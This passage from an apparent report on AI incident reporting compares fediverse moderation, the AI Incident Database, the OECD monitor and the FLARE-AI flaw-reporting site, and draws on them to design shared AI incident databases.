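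Waiting for agreement would also be dangerous in an emergency. Notes that got a verdict received it a median of about six hours after they were written, and a tenth of them took roughly two days. A submission to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described a sample of popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton on X. Only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. A hospital that has confirmed a dosing error should warn its doctors immediately, even if people still disagree about the severity label.

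Small databases wouldn't have enough volunteer time for this many people to rate every report. At 81 ratings per report and 1.5 minutes per rating, each report would take about two hours. The imagined database with 90 reports a week would need 183 hours of volunteer time a week but has only 20. Five volunteers are also too few for an algorithm to infer viewpoints reliably. For the few reports where severity is in dispute, the database could instead ask a doctor, a software developer and a patient advocate to each write an assessment before seeing the others'.

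An incident database should also tell reporters why a decision is taking so long. "Needs More Ratings" can mean that hardly anyone has looked at a note or that dozens of people have looked and disagreed. Someone whose report is waiting for a reviewer may only need to wait, while someone whose report has divided the reviewers could send more evidence. Because the results on publication are uncertain, a database can't assume this would keep people reporting, but it would give them a more useful answer.

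Chatbots could reduce incident reporting in a way that Community Notes data can't measure. A patient who asks a chatbot whether the dose it gave was right may get an apology and a corrected figure within seconds, and see no reason to tell anyone else. The developer may have the conversation in its logs, but the error would never reach an outside database. The chatbot could offer to draft and send a report, although machine-written reports would add to the work of the people who sort them.

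## How independent fediverse servers share reports and blocklists

The fediverse is a network of thousands of social media sites, called servers, run by different people and groups. No single owner controls how it works or holds all its data, as X does with Community Notes. It is a federated system, meaning that the servers operate independently but exchange information under shared technical rules. Fediverse moderators have spent years trying to pass reports between servers, and the databases, companies and regulators that receive AI reports are similarly independent of each other.

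Fediverse servers work a little like email providers, because someone with an account on one can follow and reply to people on others. The best-known software for running a server is Mastodon, which resembles Twitter. Each server has its own rules and its own moderators, most of whom are volunteers. *Labour pains* (Spencer-Smith and Tomaz, 2025) points out that the nonprofit that develops Mastodon has no technical means of suspending a server or banning a user, so it cannot settle a dispute between two servers.

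### A report from server A about an account on server B

A guide by moderators of the Mastodon server Hachyderm (2024) explains how reporting works in version 4.2 of the software. Suppose a user on server A wants to report an abusive post by someone on server B. The user selects the post, chooses a category such as spam or a broken rule, and can add a comment. Server A's moderators always receive the report. Server B's moderators receive it only if the user chooses to forward it, and Mastodon's guide for app developers lists forwarding as off by default.

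If the user does forward the report, server A sends server B a short message. According to Mastodon's technical documentation, the message contains links to the reported account and posts, along with the comment. It comes from an account that represents all of server A, so server B's moderators don't learn who complained. This protects the reporter, but anyone on server B with a question has to go through server A's moderators.

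| | Server A's moderators | Server B's moderators |
|---|---|---|
| See who sent the report | Yes | No, only the name of server A |
| See the category the reporter chose | Yes | No, it always appears as "Other" |
| Can hide the post from server A's users | Yes | Yes, by deleting it |
| Can warn the person who posted it | No | Yes |
| Can delete the account | No | Yes |
| Hear automatically what the other team did | No | No |

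Because the category is lost, server B's moderators have to redo the triage, opening every forwarded report to find out whether it concerns a rude reply or something illegal.

Server A's moderators can protect their own users, but people on every other server will still see the account. Fedi.Tips' *Reporting problematic content or nasty behaviour to moderators on the Fediverse* therefore usually recommends forwarding the report to server B, except when that whole server seems hostile, since its moderators may sympathise with the abuser.

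If server B's moderators ignore the report, the software doesn't notify anyone. The reporter never learns whether a moderator on either server opened or closed it. Server A's moderators can ask server B's, but until they hear back they can't tell whether the other team rejected the report, privately warned the reported user or never logged in.

Reports can also lose information over time. Mastodon links to reported posts instead of copying them, so a report goes blank 30 days after someone deletes the post. Hachyderm suggests pasting the text of posts into the moderators' comments to preserve it. If the user didn't forward the original report, server A's moderators have to create a new one to send, and they can't include posts that only the author's followers can see. Moderators also can't merge or cross-reference reports about the same post. Newer versions may have fixed some of these problems,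 although Mastodon's current documentation still shows no category in the forwarded message.

### Cutting off a whole server

When server B's moderators don't act, server A can defederate, which means cutting off all contact with server B. Users of the two servers can no longer see each other's posts, and Mastodon deletes any follower connections between them.

Many major servers defederated from Gab, a network that promoted far-right and white supremacist content, after it joined the fediverse in 2019. Spencer-Smith and Tomaz describe the result as effective self-regulation. Gab could still publish, but it had lost most of its audience in the fediverse.

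Most cases are harder, because defederation also punishes people who have done nothing wrong. Two of the 12 people interviewed for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) wanted to block very large servers such as mastodon.social, which they considered poorly moderated, but this would have separated their own users from many people. In February 2024, mastodon.social had about a fifth of all registered Mastodon users. A threat to cut off a server is less credible when the server is large, even though poor moderation there affects more people.

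Moderators can also take the milder step of limiting, or silencing, another server. Their users can still follow individual accounts on that server, but those accounts become less visible to users who don't follow them.

### Blocklists and the errors they spread

Moderators warn each other about bad servers under the hashtag #fediblock. Roth and Lai (2024), in *Securing Federated Platforms*, found that moderators had trouble judging these warnings without seeing the behaviour themselves. One moderator interviewed by Zhang, Hwang and colleagues also worried about organised false reports, because right-wing users on other platforms had got queer people banned by mass-reporting them.

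Many servers also keep a blocklist, a list of the servers they have cut off or limited, and some share theirs for others to copy. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues checked the public "About" pages of 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 (20.1%) published their blocklist, and 169 of those, about 9% of all the servers checked, gave reasons for any of their blocks. Large servers published their lists more often (45.3% of those with at least 1,000 users, compared with 13.9% of those with 10 to 24).

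A few widely used lists combine the decisions of many servers. One, called Seirdy Tier-0, normally includes a server only if it appears on at least 15 of 27 other blocklists. Some of those 27 may have copied each other, so 15 listings may not represent 15 separate judgments. Suppose the moderator behind one of the lists blocks a harmless server by mistake, and 14 of the others import that list. The harmless server then qualifies, although only one person judged it. Tier-0's maintainer can overrule the count but does not name the 27 sources, so outsiders can't check how independent they are.

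Some moderators review other servers' blocks before adopting them. The administrator of Mastodon.uno, the largest Italian server, told Spencer-Smith and Tomaz that when other Italian servers block someone, the team discusses the case and blocks only if it agrees. Its block therefore adds a second judgement to the first. Most of the seven servers in that study decided on blocks case by case and avoided importing whole lists.

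Mistakes in a shared blocklist are harder to correct than to copy. If the maintainer removes a harmless server that was listed by mistake, anyone who downloaded an earlier version still has the error until they compare it with the new one. Tools that synchronise lists automatically can spread the correction if they also remove old entries, but they can spread a new mistake just as quickly. The maintainer of Tier-0 acknowledges that manual review makes updates slow. The maintainers of other lists warn of a bias towards English-language sources or the perspectives of richer countries, so a server that uses another language may have more trouble getting a fair review.

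People can also misuse shared lists on purpose. One of Roth and Lai's interviewees feared that bad actors would use them to silence marginalised groups.

Even so, blocklists are becoming more common. Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS), a nonprofit that supports fediverse moderators, surveys them every year. In its *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report* (2025), 58% of respondents used blocklists, up from 50% in 2024. IFTAS says overwhelmed small communities are "forced to adopt blocklists they can't vet". A volunteer who runs a server alone may have to choose between trusting a stranger's list and leaving users exposed to abuse.

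### Threats that no single server can see

A blocklist works against an obviously bad server, but some campaigns spread their accounts across many ordinary servers. Roth and Lai studied spam, fake accounts and coordinated manipulation, which they call "collective security risks", by comparing the moderation tools of different platforms and interviewing 32 developers, moderators and researchers in groups.

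The Twitter account "Crystal Johnson" posed as an African-American woman but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Most of its posts were true, so a moderator reviewing a single post would have found little reason to remove it. The account deceived people about who ran it and how it worked with other accounts.

Suppose someone creates 300 such accounts and puts three on each of 100 servers. Each team of moderators sees three unremarkable users. Anyone who could compare all 100 servers might notice that the accounts appeared in the same week and shared the same links. Twitter's staff could make that comparison across their whole platform, but in the fediverse each team sees only its own queue and any reports that other servers choose to forward. Roth and Lai found no built-in way for a report to alert a wider group of servers to a shared threat.

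In October 2025, a pro-Russian propaganda network created hundreds of accounts across different fediverse services. IFTAS published signs that moderators could use to recognise the accounts, but it also noted that some servers were not removing them, so sharing information helped only where a moderator was available and willing to act on it.

### Who reads the forwarded reports

The 2025 IFTAS survey suggests that many servers have few moderators available. It covers 184 services with 290 moderators and about seven million accounts, roughly 42% of all known fediverse accounts. Only 16.8% of the services had round-the-clock moderation. In IFTAS's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), a respondent with no backup said, "If I disappear for a week, everything piles up". A forwarded report may go unanswered because the receiving server's only moderator is ill.

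The survey found one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 a year earlier. The workload per moderator seems to have almost tripled, but IFTAS cautions that the change could also come from moderators leaving, growth in accounts or a different mix of services answering the survey.

The mix of services in the survey could greatly affect the overall number of accounts per moderator. Suppose 183 small services have 280 moderators and 280,000 active accounts between them, or one moderator per 1,000 accounts. If one giant service with ten moderators and 735,000 active accounts joins the survey, the overall figure becomes one per 3,500, although nobody's workload has changed. The real survey is similarly uneven, since 47% of respondents host fewer than 100 accounts. To measure the change in workload, IFTAS would need to compare services that answered in both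 years.

Other results point to a fragile workforce. One in five moderators reported trauma or burnout, about the same share as in every survey since 2023. As on Wikipedia, a survey of current moderators probably misses some of the most exhausted, who have quit. The share of moderators who were new that year fell from 18.4% to 8.6%, although a change in who responded could explain part of that drop too.

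Only 8% of services pay their moderators, usually when there is donation money left over, which is rare. The services that shared their finances raised a combined $13,933 a month and had fixed costs of $21,402, so they were about $7,500 short before paying anyone.

### How the coordinator ran out of money

IFTAS tried to do some of this work once for all servers. Its FediCheck tool let servers subscribe to reviewed blocklists. It also piloted a service that scanned for child sexual abuse images and helped servers with legally required reports. It set up a forum, IFTAS Connect, where moderators could share advice.

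For this work, IFTAS (2025) planned a budget of $1.2 million for 2025, rising to $1.9 million for 2027, to pay for content analysts, developers, legal support and full-time leadership. When IFTAS announced that it had not raised enough, it thanked the community for just over $5,000 in extra donations since January, about 0.4% of the year's budget.

IFTAS closed most of its services in 2025, including the image scanning, FediCheck and a programme to protect moderators from harassment. The newsletter Fediverse Report called this a double blow because the fediverse lost both the services and an organisation that moderators trusted enough to build shared tools around. Soon afterwards, IFTAS's *Staying the Course* said that the remaining work had funding for at least a year. But by the time it published the survey report, IFTAS described itself as critically underfunded, with one unpaid person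 working full-time.

The forum closed on 30 October 2025, partly for financial reasons. Several hundred moderators had signed up, but IFTAS (2025) reported that few stayed active and concluded that moderators might need smaller groups that form naturally. The survey similarly found that moderators preferred informal, real-time chat. People with little spare time may not want another site to visit.

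IFTAS still publishes security alerts, runs private chat groups and maintains an advice library and two blocklists. One person can run these, whereas a scanning service needs software, staff and legal advice. One of the blocklists covers abandoned servers. In alerts copied on Elektrine's *sw isac advisory*, IFTAS named a server that botnets had overrun, said its operators had not answered reports, direct messages or emails, and asked whether anyone had a contact there. This avoids treating neglect as malice and gives an absent administrator a chance to respond.

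Others are trying to improve the shared technical rules. Emelia S. (2025) announced in December that a volunteer trust and safety taskforce had applied for a grant to pay people to write specifications. But some moderators distrust any central body. A few survey respondents accused IFTAS of collecting data or building tools for government and corporate control, so money alone would not have persuaded everyone to take part.

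### A paid coordinator during a surge of abuse

Abuse of LGBTQ+ communities on Discord, a group-chat platform, increases every June during Pride Month. In 2021, a paid employee of the company coordinated experienced volunteer moderators to help the communities most at risk. Discord's communities are also called "servers", but they all run on the company's own systems. *Pride and Professionalization in Volunteer Moderation* (Seering, Dym and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with the employee and 11 of the moderators involved.

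The employee invited communities to ask for help and recruited volunteers from a Discord group for the platform's most experienced moderators. Ten communities applied, but three later decided they could manage alone. More than 60 volunteers joined the other seven, which together had about 1.1 million members. One large gaming community realised on the afternoon of 1 June that it needed help. It found ten volunteers within half an hour and spent the next half hour explaining its procedures to them.

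Almost everyone interviewed thought the effort had succeeded, though the researchers had expected newcomers to struggle in unfamiliar communities. They suggest several reasons. The communities had written instructions for new moderators. The volunteers were among the top few hundred of Discord's hundreds of thousands of moderators, and many already knew each other. They mostly handled clear-cut abuse such as slurs, and left policy decisions to the regular teams.

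The study has no comparison group and did not measure how quickly moderators removed abuse, so it can't show how much the volunteers reduced the harm. People who found the experience frustrating may also have been less willing to give an interview. The effort relied on trust that Discord had built over several years, which the researchers estimate probably took tens of thousands of hours of work. The volunteers interviewed did not consider it exploitation to give their time to a profitable company, but one wanted Discord to offer psychological support.

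The employee's salary didn't depend on donations from the communities that needed help, and the company already had a list of people it trusted. IFTAS had to build trust and raise money at the same time, for servers it didn't own. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that pay was the deciding factor, but they suggest that a coordinator should be in place before a surge begins.

### What a federation of AI incident databases would need

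Nobody has tested these lessons on AI incident databases, so what follows is inference. Suppose the operators of several independent databases agree to forward reports to each other, and three hospitals each send a different database a report of a dosing error by the same AI scribe. The staff of each database see a single odd event, much as the moderators of each fediverse server see three ordinary accounts.

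The databases would need shared identifiers to combine these reports safely. Each report could get a permanent number that stays with it when someone forwards it, and a second number could link all reports about the same incident. Without these, four reports that each reach three databases could look like twelve. Mastodon's forwarded messages carry an identifier, but moderators using version 4.2 can't search for it or link reports, so the databases' software would have to let reviewers do both. A forwarded report should also keep its original category, even if the receiving database defines incidents differently, so that the reviewers there can see that someone considered it urgent.

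Databases would also have to acknowledge forwarded reports. The software could confirm receipt automatically, and within a week a person could reply that the database had accepted the report, rejected it, needed more information or was the wrong place for it. If partners forwarded 30 reports a week to the imagined database with five volunteers, and each reply took two minutes, the replies would take one of the team's 20 weekly hours, enough time to review three reports. But senders would know when to try somewhere else. These replies are more important when a report goes to many bodies at once, as it does with FLARE-AI, because each recipient might assume that another is dealing with it.

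Defederation would be a poor penalty for a database whose operators don't reply. The other databases would lose its reports, and the people who sent those reports would suffer most. The partners could instead publish how many forwarded reports the operators of each database have left unanswered, and list a database as inactive if nobody there responds for a month.

Corrections would have to reach every copy of an entry. If a volunteer names the wrong company as the maker of the scribe and four other databases copy the entry, a reader who finds it in five places may take that as confirmation. Each copy should name the database whose team did the investigation, and a correction to the original should trigger a notice that the other four teams have to confirm. Teams could also check entries themselves, as Mastodon.uno's team does before it blocks a server, and mark the ones they have checked.

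A coordinator has to maintain the numbering, follow up on unanswered reports and keep a current list of contacts. Every database would benefit from this work whether or not it helped pay for it, which is the volunteer's dilemma again, with organisations instead of witnesses. Relying on donations would therefore be risky, particularly if the members, like many fediverse servers, can barely cover their own costs. A fixed membership fee or a multi-year grant would be safer. Money from AI developers could also help, if they had no say over which reports the coordinator pursued.

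The coordinator could also keep a list of trained reviewers from different databases who could help when a faulty model update causes a surge of reports. As on Discord, these reviewers could start with clear-cut tasks such as finding duplicates, while the database's own team handled disputed cases. Each database should keep its own copy of the shared numbers and contacts in case the coordinator closes. When IFTAS closed its services, it released the code for FediCheck and promised to keep its library online, but servers that relied on IFTAS to scan images had to find another way to scan them.

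## How the AI Incident Database is edited and funded

The AI Incident Database is a public record of harms and near misses involving AI. It launched in November 2020, and the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs it. It lists only two editors, and one of them has submitted more than half of its incidents himself, whereas the imagined database in earlier sections had five volunteers who reviewed other people's reports.

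### From web form to published record

Anyone can report a failure by pasting a link or filling in a longer form. Both kinds of submission go into a review queue, but editors process complete forms before bare links, according to the front page of the AI Incident Database.

The form has fields for the source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes what happens next.

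| Step | Who does it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a source | Anyone, including the editors | Find a public account, such as a news story, court filing or company statement |
| Check the source | Editor | Compare the submitted text and dates with the original |
| Look for duplicates | Editor | Search by company, system, place and distinctive phrases |
| Decide what it is | Editor | Classify it as an incident, a hazard (which the database calls an "issue") or neither |
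| Write the record | Editor | Choose a date, write a title and about 500 characters of description, and tag the companies, systems and people involved |
| Publish | Editor | Run a final check for unsupported claims |

The editors separate reports, which are sources, from incidents, which are the database's own short, numbered accounts of events. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice becomes a second report on the same incident.

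To count as an incident, a submission has to describe a specific event in which an identifiable AI system helped cause harm or a near miss. At least one source has to support the essential facts. Editors don't investigate whether the source is right. They use words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly" to show that they are recording a claim.

If an AI scribe wrote the wrong dose in a draft note and the doctor corrected it, the error would be a borderline case for the database. Atherton and McGregor count a near miss only when something independent of the AI system prevents the harm, such as a bank employee who stops a transfer to a scammer. They normally exclude errors in a private legal draft that someone catches before filing it, and a doctor who checks a draft note does much the same thing. However, the database does include a case in which a clinician reportedly intervened to prevent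 a sepsis alert from leading to potentially inappropriate fluids for a dialysis patient.

The doctor would also need a public source. The editors will accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. But a doctor may not be able to post about a patient's notes.

### Who does the work and who pays

In May 2023, the database had four editors, two staff and two volunteers, according to *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023). Half had become editors by submitting many good reports, the kind of gradual path that the Wikipedia researchers recommend.

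By mid-2026, the AI Incident Database's *About* page listed only two current editors: Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, and Sean McGregor, the founder and executive director. Of the other three 2023 editors, it listed two as having served in the past and one as a former consultant. Atherton, who teaches at Georgetown University, was a volunteer in 2023. It was unclear from the page whether the Collaborative paid either current editor, so the database could have had zero, one or two volunteer editors in 2026.

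The page lists more engineers than editors. Four of the people listed work for the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety research organisation UL Research Institutes. The institute became a partner in February 2024 and provides "substantial support". The Collaborative also has sponsors, grants and individual donors.

In January, McGregor (2026) appealed for more money in *Funding the AIID*. Hosting costs had jumped in December, when traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free. In November, visitors had transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. McGregor wondered whether some of them were AI agents.

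According to the post, contributions would pay for adding and labelling incidents, hosting, software maintenance, better methods for recording incidents, and new projects such as specialised databases. It gives no fundraising target, so outsiders can't tell how large the funding gap is. IFTAS, by contrast, published a budget for its fediverse work, although it failed to raise the money. McGregor called the post "Part I", but no second part had appeared on the AI Incident Database's *Blog* by mid-August.

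McGregor doubts that philanthropy suits routine maintenance and hopes to find long-term sponsors among companies that sell governance, risk and compliance services. The Collaborative planned a one-year trial with a few of them, led by Trustible. Sponsors would get early access to the data, joint branding and "direct input into the development of the database".

These companies have a commercial reason to keep the database running, so they could be steadier funders than donors. But they may have clients whose failures appear in it, and they may want editors to prioritise incidents that help sell compliance software. The Collaborative could reduce the risk of sponsors influencing the editing by publishing what each one pays and keeping them out of decisions about individual incidents.

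### What the quarterly figures count

Atherton regularly publishes a list of new incident numbers. The first row below comes from Atherton (2025), and the others from three editions of *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

| Period | Incident numbers | New incidents |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
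| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |

The last figure is 36% higher than the one before it, but many of the newly added incidents are old, so the increase does not mean that AI caused 36% more harm. Going by the dates in Atherton's list for May to July, only 56 of the 148 incidents happened in those three months. Another 35 happened earlier in 2026, 53 happened before 2026, and four have no date.

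The editor's choice of what to research also affects the total. Reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases. About 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase over the previous quarter. In that quarter, Atherton had searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents the database had missed. If he had spent those weeks on Indonesian newspapers instead, the database would probably show a cluster in Indonesia.

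Atherton warns readers not to treat these clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The figures roughly measure output, which rose from about eight incidents a week to eleven, but an incident that needs three days of research counts the same as one that takes twenty minutes.

### How long submissions wait

The database publishes little about how quickly it processes submissions. Its *Apps and Summaries* page links to a view of submissions and a chart of reporting lag, but the chart shows the time between an incident and the first published report about it. The database does not appear to publish regular figures on how many submissions are waiting, how long they wait or how many the editors reject. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the backlog is growing.

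Material seems to have piled up. In December 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described a backlog of submissions that did not meet the definition of an incident. Many warned about something that had not yet happened, such as a way to fool an AI system by altering a street sign. The team created the "issue" category partly to hold these reports. The *About* page also credits two university groups with collecting many incidents that are still "pending ingestion".

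The dates in the May to July list roughly show the delay between an event and its entry. Of the incidents with a date, 53 (37%) happened before 2026, so they took at least four months to enter the database. Some of these delays came from waiting for news coverage or court proceedings rather than for an editor. A researcher could separate the two kinds of delay by comparing successive copies of the database, which anyone can download, to see when each incident number first appeared.

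### Judgements that slow editors down

Even a complete submission can take editors a lot of work. One 2023 editor said it took a long time to find out when the harm first occurred and who had developed the system. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and identified four recurring difficulties.

Many incidents have no clear date. Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm continued after the accusations because some families lost their children to foster care. Editors could also record this case as one incident or as thousands. The 2026 guide gives them an order of preference for dates, starting with the event itself, then the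 first known harm, and ending with the source's publication date.

Another difficulty is that an AI system can fail many people in the same way. If ten million people use a chatbot and one in 100,000 gets a dangerous answer, a hundred people are affected. Writing a full record for each would take two editors weeks and add little information.

The database uses the term "variant" for a repeat of a known incident that involves the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. Suppose two hospitals publish accounts of the same AI scribe getting alternate-day tablets wrong. Editors could record the second case as a variant of the first instead of writing it up from scratch. McGregor and colleagues also hoped that developers could use collections of variants to test new models on inputs that had caused harm before.

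This depends on knowing which system failed. If the second hospital didn't name its scribe, Atherton and McGregor would normally advise editors only to link the two incidents as related. Scam reports have the same problem, because victims rarely know which tool made a fake video. From November 2025 to January 2026, editors gave separate incident numbers to at least five scams that impersonated Elon Musk. Grouping them would save work but could hide that they had different victims in different countries.

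Editors also struggle with harm spread across society. One entry concerns a finding that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to identify who was harmed by any one recommendation, even if the overall effect was damaging. Paeth and colleagues say the database includes such cases. The 2026 guide seems stricter, since it classes a study of a general pattern as an issue unless editors can identify specific events.

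Finally, public sources often leave out technical details. A news story may omit which model a company used, or whether the harm would have happened without it. Developers know more, but their logs may be incomplete or gone. One scheme for classifying incidents in the database therefore marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". When Paeth and colleagues wrote, researchers had applied this scheme to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the total.

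### A monitor that gathers news automatically

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, instead collects news articles automatically for its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AI writes the summaries and explains why each event counts as an incident or a hazard. In November 2026, the monitor listed about 18,935 events.

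An earlier copy of the OECD page, whose newest entry was dated 16 September, listed about 17,048 entries. The monitor therefore grew by almost 1,900 entries in roughly eight weeks. The AI Incident Database had assigned fewer incident numbers than that in total by the end of July.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public accounts found by editors and other submitters | News articles from a commercial database |
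| Size | 1,618 incident numbers by July 2026, not counting hazards | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
| Labour | Two named editors write and check the records | Software gathers articles, and AI summarises and classifies them |
| Forecasts of future harm | Not incidents | Can count as hazards |

The monitor covers many countries quickly, and nobody has to decide each week which country's press to search. Its entries for 10 November alone include events in Serbia, Turkey, Bulgaria and South Korea.

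But it includes a lot that the AI Incident Database's editors would not count as incidents. Recent hazards include a forecast of job losses in Germany over 15 years, Norway's limits on new data centres, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components. Some labels also contradict their summaries. One summary describes AI-assisted hacking in Hyderabad "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the explanation of its label states that no harm has occurred.

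A reader can spot this kind of mistake because the monitor publishes its reasoning, but checking 34 new entries a day would take more labour than the AI Incident Database has. The two could work well together if the monitor's software found possible incidents in many languages and editors then checked the most serious ones.

The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could have fallen because AI has become safer, or because newspapers are publishing more AI stories on other subjects, such as AI companies' share prices.

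### What incomplete records can reveal

Public health agencies have long worked with incomplete reports of disease. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), including McGregor, examined whether similar methods could work for AI incidents. They wanted to place each type of harm in one of six phases, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and controlled cases.

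California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. The researchers compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's monthly count of incidents involving such cars. The database had at most four incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions.

The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123), so variation in one explains about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months did not produce a significant correlation either. When the researchers assigned a phase to each month, the phases from the two sources matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

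The comparison is imperfect because the database's series included events outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. The paper also counts 85 months, although its stated dates span only 74. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to use the database's monthly totals to judge whether self-driving cars are becoming more dangerous.

Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't show how risky a system is, because the count also depends on how much people use it. If collisions involving self-driving cars double from 10 to 20 a month while the distance driven rises from one million miles to four million, the rate falls from ten per million miles to five. California publishes the miles driven, but most AI systems have no comparable public figure. A hospital could calculate such a rate for its AI scribe by dividing confirmed dosing errors by the number of notes that mention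 medication.

Abraham and colleagues think that experts can still learn from the database if they read the reports instead of counting them. They used it to identify three turning points in California: Waymo's early testing in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. These were changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was. The researchers also read the reports themselves and probably already knew the history, so they have not yet shown that an independent panel would reach the same conclusions.

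No mandatory record of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) existed for comparison. The researchers found a lasting rise from March 2022 after adjusting for media attention and the availability of software, but they did not adjust for the amount of editing. The Collaborative advertised for its founding staff that same month, Lam and two other future editors joined in May and June, and the number of incidents in the database more than doubled that year. Some of the apparent rise in deepfakes could therefore reflect a larger team.

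Such claims can spread quickly. In February 2026, Atherton described deepfake fraud as "a default business model" in a blog post rounding up 108 incidents that an editor had selected. Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, *The Guardian* published an article whose headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

### Which failures never enter

The database publishes a leaderboard of the people who submit the most. In mid-2026, it credited Atherton with 902 new incidents, "Anonymous" with 156 and Khoa Lam, a former editor, with 93. Atherton's total is about 56% of all incident numbers assigned by the end of July. The work is almost as concentrated as in the Reddit community where one moderator performed 72% of the actions. Output could fall sharply if Atherton left.

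The leaderboard gives regular contributors some public credit, but there is no evidence on whether it encourages them. It ranks people by volume, so someone who submits one well-documented account of their own experience will never rank near the top. It also can't show how many people submitted something and gave up after hearing nothing. Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 submitters by name, a small group for a database that covers the whole world.

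Most of these people find incidents in the news, which the database has relied on from the beginning. Its founders gathered early incidents partly by reading the first three pages of Google results, according to the AI Incident Database. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that this favours wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect the database to under-record harm to marginalised groups, harm inside private organisations and harm that looks like ordinary administration.

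The May to July list shows how much publicity affects which incidents get recorded. At least 11 of its 148 titles concern AI-generated errors in court or tribunal documents, while none mentions an AI medical scribe. Opposing lawyers look for errors in court filings, and judges often describe them in public rulings. Medical notes are confidential, and a doctor can correct one without anyone else noticing, so the difference doesn't mean that lawyers' AI tools make more mistakes than doctors' do.

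Companies hold many of the missing records. McGregor writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that, after eight years, the network of organisations sharing incident data has not developed as hoped. A company that writes a frank account of a harm may have to hand it over if someone sues, so its lawyers have a reason to discourage writing one. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which contain similar information but are not labelled as incidents.

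More volunteers would help find local news stories and clear old submissions, but they couldn't find a failure that nobody has made public. The hospital could help get the scribe's dosing errors into the database by publishing a short account, without patient details, that gives the product's name and version, the type of prescription affected and the number of notes checked. Two editors could turn that into a useful record fairly quickly, and a second hospital with the same scribe would know what to look for.

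## FLARE-AI and the sorting of AI flaw reports

If a hospital publishes an account of its AI scribe's dosing errors, the scribe's maker will probably hear about it, but other companies may sell scribes built on the same underlying model, and nobody is required to tell them. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is a website that aims to let people describe a flaw once and send the report to every organisation it concerns. Its creators launched it as a demo in July 2026. Easier reporting should increase the number of reports that someone has to read.

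### Twelve systems that ask for different things

To design the site, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, which they visited between July 2025 and January 2026. AI developers run four of them. The rest belong to security organisations, incident databases and the OECD, which had designed a reporting framework but not yet opened a public form.

Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Nine offer a way to make a report public, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest has 53.

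| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Accepts anonymous reports | Coordinates with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, run by a US nonprofit | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
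| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

HackerOne and Bugcrowd are companies that handle security reports for other organisations.

Longer forms do not always collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's form has seven fields and covers 11 of the kinds the researchers looked for, while the AI Incident Database's form has 19 fields and covers nine, partly because its editors work out other details later. Only two of the 12 forms include a question about whether the flaw is already public. Organisations that receive reports said they needed to know this to set priorities, presumably because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they read about it.

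Reporters also have to work out which flaws each organisation accepts. Google, for example, defines four kinds of attack through prompts, but its vulnerability programme covers only three. Many AI researchers did not know that some of these reporting channels existed.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues showed prototypes of FLARE-AI to 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest groups were academics (14) and employees of AI developers (9). People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Security researchers also tested the form by reporting flaws they had found earlier.

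Comments from the 49 experts consulted led to many small changes. The researchers changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original seemed to make reporters admit to breaking rules. They added an "unknown" option so that people wouldn't have to guess which model they had used. They also split the severity rating in two, because a slightly misleading answer may do little harm to one person but a lot across a whole society. But the experts all worked in or near the field, mostly in North America and Europe, so the consultation cannot show how an ordinary patient would cope with the form.

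### One flaw in three chatbots

Suppose a pharmacist asks chatbots from three companies to turn a prescription into a calendar, and all three schedule a tablet every day when the prescription is for every other day. No patient has followed the calendars yet.

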